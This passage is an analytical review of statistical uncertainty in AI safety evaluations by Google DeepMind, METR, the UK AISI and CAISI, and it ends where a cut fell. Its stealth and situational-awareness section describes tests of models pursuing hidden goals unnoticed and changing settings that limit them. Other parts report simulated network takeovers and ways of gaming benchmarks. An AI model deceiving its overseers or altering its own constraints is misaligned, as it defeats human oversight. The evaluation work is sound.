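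Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times and computed 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing 16 of those runs and recording the best. This resamples attempts and keeps the tasks fixed, as OpenAI did for o3. If the draws are with replacement, as is usual for a bootstrap, the interval runs from the fifth-best of the 24 results to the best. The upper end is the best result because about half of the draws include it. The lower end is the fifth-best because 5.4% of draws miss all of the top four runs, but only 2.4% miss all of the top five. The interval therefore can't allow for a score higher than the model has already achieved, although in a safety test the possibility of a higher score matters more than that of a lower one.

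The average RE-Bench score rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 1 matches a human-written solution. Google DeepMind says the model is still below the alert threshold, but gives no number for the threshold and no interval for either average. If the average still covers five tasks, a gain of 0.23 on every task would be convincing, but a gain of 1.15 on one task and none on the others would make the average gain equal to its own standard error, and chance in the selection of tasks could easily explain it. The card gives details for only one task, in which the model cut the running time of a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Without scores for the other tasks, a reader can't tell whether the model became better at research engineering in general. The 1.27 also comes from Deep Think mode, and the card doesn't specify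 the mode for the 1.04.

### Stealth, situational awareness and manipulation

Two suites of challenges test whether a model could deceive the people overseeing it. In the stealth challenges, the model has to pursue a hidden goal without arousing suspicion. In the situational awareness challenges, it has to work out facts about its own set-up and use them, for example by finding and changing a setting that limits the length of its answers. An early version of Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the 11 situational awareness challenges, with 50 attempts at each challenge.

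Google DeepMind seems to define "solved" more strictly for situational awareness challenges than for cyber challenges. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently, but it places the model below the alert threshold because its performance on the other challenges was "inconsistent". A model could solve a cyber challenge by succeeding once in 75 attempts, but fail a situational awareness challenge on which it succeeded much more often.

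The near-100% figure is also more informative than a count. If it means 49 successes out of 50, the true rate on that challenge is between 89% and almost 100%, so readers can conclude that the model succeeds at it reliably. The figure would still be weak evidence of how the model performs on other challenges.

The manipulation study samples people instead of tasks. Google DeepMind recruited 610 participants and compared those who talked to a model instructed to persuade them with those who read flashcards. It found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A caption gives 421 participants in the chatbot condition and 189 in the control "for each model", but these add up to the 610 in the whole study, so it is unclear whether the two models shared the 421.

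The Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If the groups were the same size as before and 20% of the control group changed their minds, the 95% interval would run from about 2.4 to 5.4. With intervals that wide, the true effect could have risen or fallen between the two models even though the reported values are equal. Taking the maximum of several measures also tends to select the one most inflated by chance.

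### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a different structure. It assesses "tracked capability levels" as well as critical ones. In biology, it puts "additional static evaluations" in a section separate from both assessments. It also combines AI research and misalignment in a chapter on loss of control.

In that chapter, Google DeepMind gives a "holistic assessment" of AI research. The company reports no significant end-to-end acceleration but says that some components "are getting automated". For Gemini 3 Pro, it had based its conclusion on the RE-Bench score. The new finding covers the whole research process, so no single task count or error bar could express its uncertainty.

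## METR's evaluations

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes the outcome of every attempt behind its best-known capability measure, the time horizon. Readers can use these outcomes to make calculations that developers' reports rarely allow. In 2026, however, METR based its assessments of the newest models mostly on other evidence, and readers can check much less of it.

### The time horizon

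A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates the length. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

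p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. On this curve, the model's predicted chance of success is 98% on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The last figure is an extrapolation, since METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

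### Families, tasks and attempts

METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The tasks belong to 79 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the usual number of attempts per task at eight, while its methodology page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. The calculation works like this:

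1. For each task, find the share of attempts that succeeded.
2. Weight each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.
3. Find the h and β that fit the weighted results best.
4. Draw families at random with replacement. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way, and within each drawn task, draw attempts. Recompute the weights and fit the curve again.
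5. Repeat step 4 many times (Kwa and colleagues did so 10,000 times) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

OpenAI's bootstrap for o3 resampled only attempts, which shows how the result would vary if the model tried the same tasks again. Resampling tasks adds the chance variation in which tasks METR included from each family, and resampling families adds the chance variation in which kinds of task it built. Each level widens the interval because there are fewer tasks than attempts, and fewer families than tasks, to average over.

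To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the invented suite's 40 tasks came in eight families of five, and half of the variance between tasks (0.075 out of 0.15) came from differences between families.

| What varies | Variance of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 0.06/400 | 30% ± 2.4 points |
| Tasks and attempts, with tasks unrelated | 0.15/40 + 0.06/400 | 30% ± 12.2 points |
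| Families, tasks and attempts | 0.075/8 + 0.075/40 + 0.06/400 | 30% ± 20.9 points |

METR's procedure would give a slightly wider interval than the last row, by less than a tenth in this example. A bootstrap over families alone already includes the variation within them, so METR's further draws within each family count some of that variation twice.

The layered interval is too wide for questions about a fixed set of tasks, such as whether scores changed when METR moved its tests to new software. The re-estimated horizons all fell within the old intervals, but METR pointed out that those intervals overstate the variation between runs on the same tasks. It therefore compared the results task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 had scored significantly higher on the old software, a difference that checking only for overlapping intervals would have missed.

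### What readers can compute from the public data

METR's public repository holds the data for both versions of the suite. Each row covers one attempt and gives the model, the task and its family, the attempt number, whether the attempt succeeded, how long the task takes a person, and whether METR measured or only estimated that time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the data to reanalyse 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Only 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so readers can check the arithmetic but cannot judge the quality of most tasks.

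To find ρ for one model, a reader should first pick tasks of similar length. Over the whole suite, ρ would mostly reflect the obvious difference between one-second tasks and 30-hour tasks, which the curve already takes into account. For a task with s successes in m attempts, the variance between attempts is

s(m − s) / (m(m − 1))

The share of variance that comes from attempts is the average of this over the chosen tasks, divided by a(1 − a), where a is the overall success rate. ρ is 1 minus that share.

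METR's published figures allow a rough estimate of ρ without the raw data. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With six attempts per task, ρ is lowest if the model solved every mixed task exactly three times. The variance between attempts is then 0.3 for the mixed tasks and 0.1 averaged over all tasks, so ρ is 1 − 0.1/0.25, or 0.6. If the mixed results are spread evenly from one success to five, ρ is 0.69. Six attempts at one task therefore give at most as much information as 1.5 attempts at different tasks.

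The correlation of 0.6 is much higher than the 0.1 METR assumed in March, when it tested an alternative to its standard fit. The standard fit treats attempts at a task as independent, but the published intervals aren't affected because the layered bootstrap doesn't depend on that assumption. Nguyen and Fithian's parameter ρ isn't comparable with the 0.6, because it measures the correlation that remains after allowing for each task's estimated difficulty.

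#### What the interval for Opus 4.6 implies

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific estimate of 12 hours literally.

A horizon isn't a proportion, so the formula p(1 − p)/SE² doesn't apply directly, but a similar one does. Near the horizon, the curve falls by β/4 for each unit of the natural logarithm of length. An error of SE in the logarithm of h is therefore equivalent to an error of β × SE/4 in a success rate of 50%. Setting the square of that equal to 0.25/n gives

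implied sample size = 4 / (β × SE)²

On a log scale, the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours implies a standard error of 0.64. With β at 0.6, that implies a sample size of about 27. METR's 228 tasks and roughly 1,800 attempts therefore give about as precise an estimate of this model's horizon as single attempts at 27 unrelated 12-hour tasks would. The figure of 27 is approximate because the formula treats β as known and the interval is lopsided. Using only the part of the interval below the estimate gives a sample size of about 65, and using only the part above gives about 15.

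### Objections to the suite

The number is small because few of the tasks are hard enough. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the 82 tasks of up to four minutes add almost no information about a model as strong as Opus 4.6, and calls for tasks that last from 16 hours to five days.

The criticism is right about what the suite needs, but failures on short tasks do affect the estimate, and they raise it. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks. METR found that other reasonable curves lower the horizons of recent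 models by up to 35%, which is still within the uncertainty intervals.

METR first responded to the shortage of long tasks by adding more. With 31 long tasks instead of 14, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, whose upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the model's horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In the same update, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

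A handful of tasks can also change an estimate substantially. With only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did so well on the five public machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any public tasks from the suite. METR considers the high scores legitimate and the drop an example of how noisy results from a small number of tasks are. *How to game the METR plot* warns that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, since these make up many of the tasks that take a few hours. A bootstrap accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not for training aimed at those tasks.

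#### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap treats human times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks labeled as longest are probably shorter than labeled, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

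*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by a modest 14%, but this covers only random error. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. METR's analysis also contained a curve-fitting mistake that inflated some recent horizons. Correcting it in March lowered them by up to 20%.

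Another dispute is about tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst refitted the public data and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The reanalysis gave 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's figure of about 15. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the hard tasks, because they fit it to all attempts at all tasks of a given length. The analyst admitted misdescribing the method but did not concede that the estimate was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The 80% horizon evidently depends heavily on the statistical model, and outsiders could discover this only because the attempts are public.

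#### Comparing models

Replying to critics in January, METR (2026) said that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models, but that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. Kwa and colleagues explain that if METR happens to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, so part of the error cancels when models are compared. For the same reason, they trust the trend over time more than any single horizon.

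METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so a reader can't get the interval for the difference between two models from their published intervals. A reader can calculate it from the public data by using the same sampled families and tasks for both models in each bootstrap draw. Even then, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

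### From measurements to judgements

In 2025, METR could use its benchmarks to argue that a model was not yet dangerous. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treated benchmark estimates as rough upper limits on real-world capability, reasoning that models rarely do as well in real work as on benchmarks. This argument works only if the model fails often enough on the test to show a limit.

By June 2026, METR's tests had stopped providing an upper bound on capabilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it couldn't set an upper bound for the model, which solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR's summary gives no success counts, so readers can't calculate a score or a confidence interval.

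METR (2026) based its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks for this and other models, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. It also used background evidence on trends and earlier models, and ran three tests of its own during ten business days of access. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. In Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, it tries to speed up the training of a small language model with limited resources. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) is a dataset that tests conceptual reasoning.

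METR found Mythos 5.1's speedrun result markedly better than those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. It found the model below expert level on the other two tests, which depend more on judgement. It concluded that the model probably can't reliably take over all the research work on a frontier project lasting several weeks. METR's statement in Anthropic's system card gives readers far less usable information than the time-horizon data do.

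| What a reader needs | Time Horizon 1.1 | Mythos 5.1 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 228 | Three tests, with no item count for LMCA; 212 benchmarks from Anthropic |
| Attempts per task | Usually six or eight, all in the data | Not stated |
| Outcomes per task | Yes | No, only comparisons in words |
| Resampling unit | Families, then tasks, then attempts | None, as there are no intervals |
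| How tasks are related | 79 labelled families | Not stated |

A reader can't calculate an effective sample size from this assessment because METR didn't publish the scores. The total of 212 benchmarks is a poor substitute because many of them test overlapping skills. If results on any two of them had a correlation of only 0.1, the 212 benchmarks would be equivalent to about ten unrelated ones under the formula for effective sample size. The index that Anthropic published for the model used 46 benchmarks.

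METR had another source that it couldn't disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Readers have to take METR's word for this limit, which is the most important part of an argument that a model is safe. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version.

METR's judgement may well be right. Its researchers could compare several kinds of evidence, and its own tests had stopped giving upper limits. But the conclusion has no error bar, and the published evidence isn't enough to construct one. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later was similar in form but used five tasks instead of three (METR, 2026).

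#### Access and redaction

METR has gained access that benchmark testing never required, in exchange for giving readers fewer numbers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

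METR's access didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. In May it also published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had seen some non-public material, wrote in its original review that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. In November it reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

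METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this approach most clearly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know which kinds of evidence are missing, but can't assess the evidence itself.

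Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. In its September card, Anthropic had given two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research, one of which was that there was no sustained twofold acceleration. Because METR's estimate is so close to that figure, the uncertainty matters more than the estimate itself. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's are both very uncertain, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

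#### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR resumed testing public models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the time-horizon results with tasks that, Newsroom America reports, take people far longer than those in the original suite. This addresses the main complaint about that suite.

The update also includes open-ended tasks, which people have to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The strength of this null result depends first on the number of designs. If there were 20, all independent, the true rate of useful ones could still be as high as 14%. More designs would lower that limit, but because they would all be attempts at one task, they could show little about how models handle other work that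 calls for research judgement.

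## The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over a whole simulated company network. It publishes how many attempts a model made and how many succeeded, figures that developers often leave out. But a model usually makes all its attempts on the same network, so they are repeated attempts at one task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies more on benchmarks with dozens or hundreds of tasks. In September 2025, NIST announced CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI has since evaluated models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

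### AISI's short hacking tasks

AISI has a "narrow" suite of 96 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, used 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Each model made five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The last column below gives the 95% interval around a score of 50%, first assuming that all attempts were independent and then assuming that every attempt at a task had the same result.

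| Level | Tasks | Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 90 | ±10 to ±23 points |
| Apprentice (1 to 3 years' experience) | 25 | 125 | ±9 to ±20 points |
| Practitioner (3 to 10 years) | 19 | 95 | ±10 to ±22 points |
| Expert (over 10 years) | 8 | 40 | ±15 to ±35 points |
| All | 70 | 350 | ±5 to ±12 points |

AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels. This finding is weak for the eight expert tasks, where a 20-point gap between two models would be within the margin of error even if all 40 attempts were independent. The comparison over all 70 tasks is more reliable.

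In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. Each model made five attempts per task at the two harder levels, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the two easier levels, the limit was 2.5 million tokens, and models up to Claude Opus 4 made ten attempts per task. AISI doesn't say how many expert tasks there were. If there were eight, the 95% interval would be about ±14 points if all attempts were independent, and ±31 points if all five attempts at a task always had the same result.

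A success rate applies only to the token limit it was measured under, because the limit is part of what counts as an attempt. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of AISI's six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit, but it solved that task every time without the limit. An error bar calculated at one limit can't account for the effect of changing it.

### Ten attempts at one network

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. It calls such simulations cyber ranges and has since built harder ones. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems. Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security and no planted way in.

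| Model | Range | Takeovers | Average steps | 95% interval for the takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Chart only | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not stated | 7% to 65% |
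| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Chart only | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | All | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | All | 74% to 100% |

The intervals are exact binomial limits, calculated from the published counts. For three takeovers in ten attempts, the lower limit is 6.7%, because at that rate three or more takeovers would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 65.2%, because at that rate three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

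An interval this wide leaves the cost of an attack very uncertain. An attacker would need about 1.5 attempts on average at the upper limit and 15 at the lower. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so a takeover would cost between about $130 and $1,270. Narrowing the interval to about ±10 percentage points would take around 80 attempts.

The counts are also too small to distinguish similar models. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the newer version of Mythos Preview as stronger than the April one. The two versions' nine takeovers of The Last Ones were split six to three, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 37% of the time. The newer version also took over Cooling Tower three times, while the April version never did. If the April version had ten attempts there too, that split would happen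 by chance 21% of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these results are weak evidence for it.

Larger differences are clear even with ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the Moonshot AI model "significantly below" the leading US models. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best two US models did so in six and seven of ten. If all three models were equally capable, a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3's one in ten and the US models' combined 13 in 20 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

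The December results left little doubt about how the models performed on Zero Energy, but they cover only that one network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the unfinished run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval for GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 72% to 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

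For a claim about hardened networks in general, though, the 12 runs have an effective sample size of 12/(1 + 11ρ), or about 1.4 with the invented suite's ρ of 0.71. If GPT-6.2 Astra could break into only 5% of such networks, there would still be a one-in-20 chance that AISI had built one it could break into. AISI concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, which is sound because a single success is enough to show it.

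The joint assessment of Kimi K3 goes further, concluding from one takeover of one network that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". That may be true, since The Last Ones has no active defenders and contains an intentional attack path, but one network is thin evidence about such systems in general. AISI is more careful elsewhere, calling its range results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has so few ranges, and leaving them out of its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete.

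### Steps within an attempt

The average number of steps completed distinguishes between models that never finish, but ten attempts at 32 steps don't provide 320 independent observations. The steps must be completed in order, so a model that stalls at step 11 fails the remaining 21 without trying them, and a model that reaches step 32 must have completed the earlier ones. The point at which the model stops therefore determines the outcome of all 32 steps in an attempt.

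The April version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 of 320 steps in total. Treating every step as independent would give a 95% interval of ±1.6 steps, which is much too narrow given the published results. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 17.7 steps. If all seven stopped at about that point, the spread between attempts would be as small as possible, but the interval would still be ±4.9 steps. If some of them had failed at the start and others just before the end, it could be as wide as ±11 steps.

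AISI's charts show a shaded band from the worst attempt to the best. AISI labels the band correctly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. More attempts narrow a confidence interval but can only widen a band from worst to best. For three older models, AISI made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million. If results at each budget followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the drop in attempts alone would narrow the band by about a third at 10 million tokens, which AISI marks with a dashed line.

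TechInformed notes that later steps also need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so going from step 11 to step 17 isn't the same progress as going from step 22 to step 28. A chain can also keep testers from measuring the skill they are interested in. On Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI points out that its failure doesn't show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

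### Error bars and HiBayES

AISI's most informative error bars are in its May analysis of time horizons. The analysis applies METR's idea to the narrow cyber tasks but focuses on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI computed 95% bands from 1,000 "hierarchical resamples of tasks/runs". This method is much like METR's layered bootstrap, but AISI does not mention task families. Resampling tasks suits AISI's claim, which it explicitly limits to tasks similar to its own.

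Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six are a random sample of such tasks, the model's true success rate on long tasks could be as low as 61%, so they alone can't show that the model is 80% reliable at that length. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could move the estimates either way, and that it has few human completion times for these six tasks.

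In May 2025, AISI had introduced a package for analysing nested data of this kind. AISI describes HiBayES as a framework for "hierarchical Bayesian modelling" of evaluations. In a basic hierarchical model, the number of successes at a task depends on that task's own success rate, p, and the success rates of all the tasks come from a common distribution:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + a, where a varies between tasks with standard deviation σ

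μ is the level for a typical task, and σ measures how much tasks differ, much as ρ does. The model estimates μ, σ and every task's p together. A tester can add more levels to the model, for example by letting groups of tasks have their own averages. "Bayesian" means the analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values, and updates it with the results. The output is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with, say, 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

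The main benefit is that each task's estimate also draws on results from the other tasks. On the invented suite, a simple statistical model of this kind (with a beta distribution in place of the formula above) would estimate a success rate of about 1% for a task that the AI model failed in all ten attempts, and about 3% for one it failed in all four. The bootstrap that OpenAI used for o3 treats both rates as exactly zero.

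AISI's 2026 posts on Mythos Preview, open-weight models and time horizons don't mention HiBayES, and neither does the joint assessment of Kimi K3. The time-horizon bands come from a bootstrap. HiBayES would add little to the range results, because data from only one network contain no information about how much networks differ. Any estimate for other networks would depend almost entirely on the prior.

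AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a newer package that also uses a hierarchical Bayesian model and could make it harder to reconstruct the underlying data from published results. The package stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has settled. Its statistical model groups responses by task, and tasks by the AI model and its settings, such as the token budget. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* gives the underlying method. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, optstop reduced the number of planned attempts by between 57% and 97%. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, a sensible precaution because one rare success may be what the test is meant to detect.

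With optstop, the number of attempts at each task depends on early results, so a reader working back from a score can't assume that every task had the same number. The package records every stopping decision, and publishing those records would solve this problem.

### CAISI's benchmark scores

CAISI's reporting has improved since its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. In that evaluation, CAISI reported scores on two cyber benchmarks without task counts, attempt counts or error bars, and referred readers to its DeepSeek report for the method. On a page about models that cheat, CAISI says that its version of Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, has 40 tasks and that the number of attempts varied between models.

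The scores support this. With 40 tasks, GPT-5's 73.5% requires at least five attempts per task (147 out of 200), Claude Opus 4's 46.9% at least four (75 out of 160) and DeepSeek R1's 16.7% at least three (20 out of 120). Kimi K2 Thinking's 40.0% is possible with any number of attempts per task, so its interval could range from ±15 points with one attempt to less than half that with five independent attempts.

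CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports a standard error for nearly every score. It doesn't give the number of attempts, but readers can work it out for the two cyber benchmarks.

CTF-Archive has 285 hacking challenges. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, which implies a sample size of about 284. The same calculation gives between 277 and 288 for the three other models with standard errors, and all four scores match a whole number of challenges solved out of 285. CAISI therefore almost certainly made one attempt at each challenge. If the challenges are unrelated to one another, the standard error is suitable for a claim about how a model would score on others like them. But with one attempt per challenge, a reader can't estimate ρ or tell how reliably a model solves any one challenge.

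The standard errors for ExploitBench, which covers 41 V8 flaws, are much less reliable. CAISI scores each attempt on the benchmark's 16 steps, which it calls capability flags. Claude Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the flags, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Those figures imply a sample size of about 2,000, as do the other three models' results. Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws, with 16 flags per attempt, would give 1,968 outcomes, and no other number of attempts fits all four standard errors.

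CAISI therefore seems to have treated every flag as an independent observation. But the flags measure progress through one exploit, like the steps in a cyber range, so a model that fails early will miss most of the later ones. The published error is equivalent to a 95% interval of ±2.2 points. If a model always captured either all or none of the flags for a flaw, the interval for flaws of this kind would be ±15 points. The correct interval is somewhere between the two. CAISI notes in other guidance that intervals widen when they account for the selection of tasks.

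The published standard errors may also be too small for results on the same 41 flaws. The July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. If both measurements had a standard error of 0.9 points, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Either correlated flags or a change in the set-up could explain the gap.

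Readers also have to check what the error bars in the two publications represent. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report uses one standard error on its benchmark charts and 95% intervals on its overall capability charts. The Kimi K3 assessment uses 95% intervals for ExploitBench, which are about twice as long as bars of one standard error would be for the same data.

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. If the flaws are a random sample, Kimi K3's true success rate on similar V8 flaws could be as high as 7%.

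### One number for many benchmarks

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single score with item response theory, the method behind Anthropic's capability index. In CAISI's version, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts θ to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, with a 95% interval of ±28. On a task that the model solves half the time, a 28-point difference changes the success rate by about 4 percentage points. CAISI reported no error bars for the nine benchmark scores behind this result. For the only cyber score, 32% on CTF-Archive, it ran part of the benchmark and estimated the rest with the same statistical model. It did not state how much of the benchmark it ran.

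CAISI doesn't explain which sources of randomness the ±28 covers. The choice of benchmarks certainly matters more than the ±28. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6, a model roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 and about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have chosen them for their results, but another reasonable set could still give a different score.

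The formula also assumes that one model is better than another by the same amount on every task. CAISI's two cyber benchmarks don't fit that assumption well. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on CTF-Archive, 70.5% to 65.6%. The CTF-Archive gap could be due to chance, but the two results still differ by much more than the formula would predict. An interval calculated from the formula will therefore be too narrow.

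Kimi K3's combined cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way the model was hosted limited what the institutes could run. They warn that this widens the score's interval. The interval may still be too narrow, because it can't account for how the model would do on other kinds of hacking.

### What the institutes withhold

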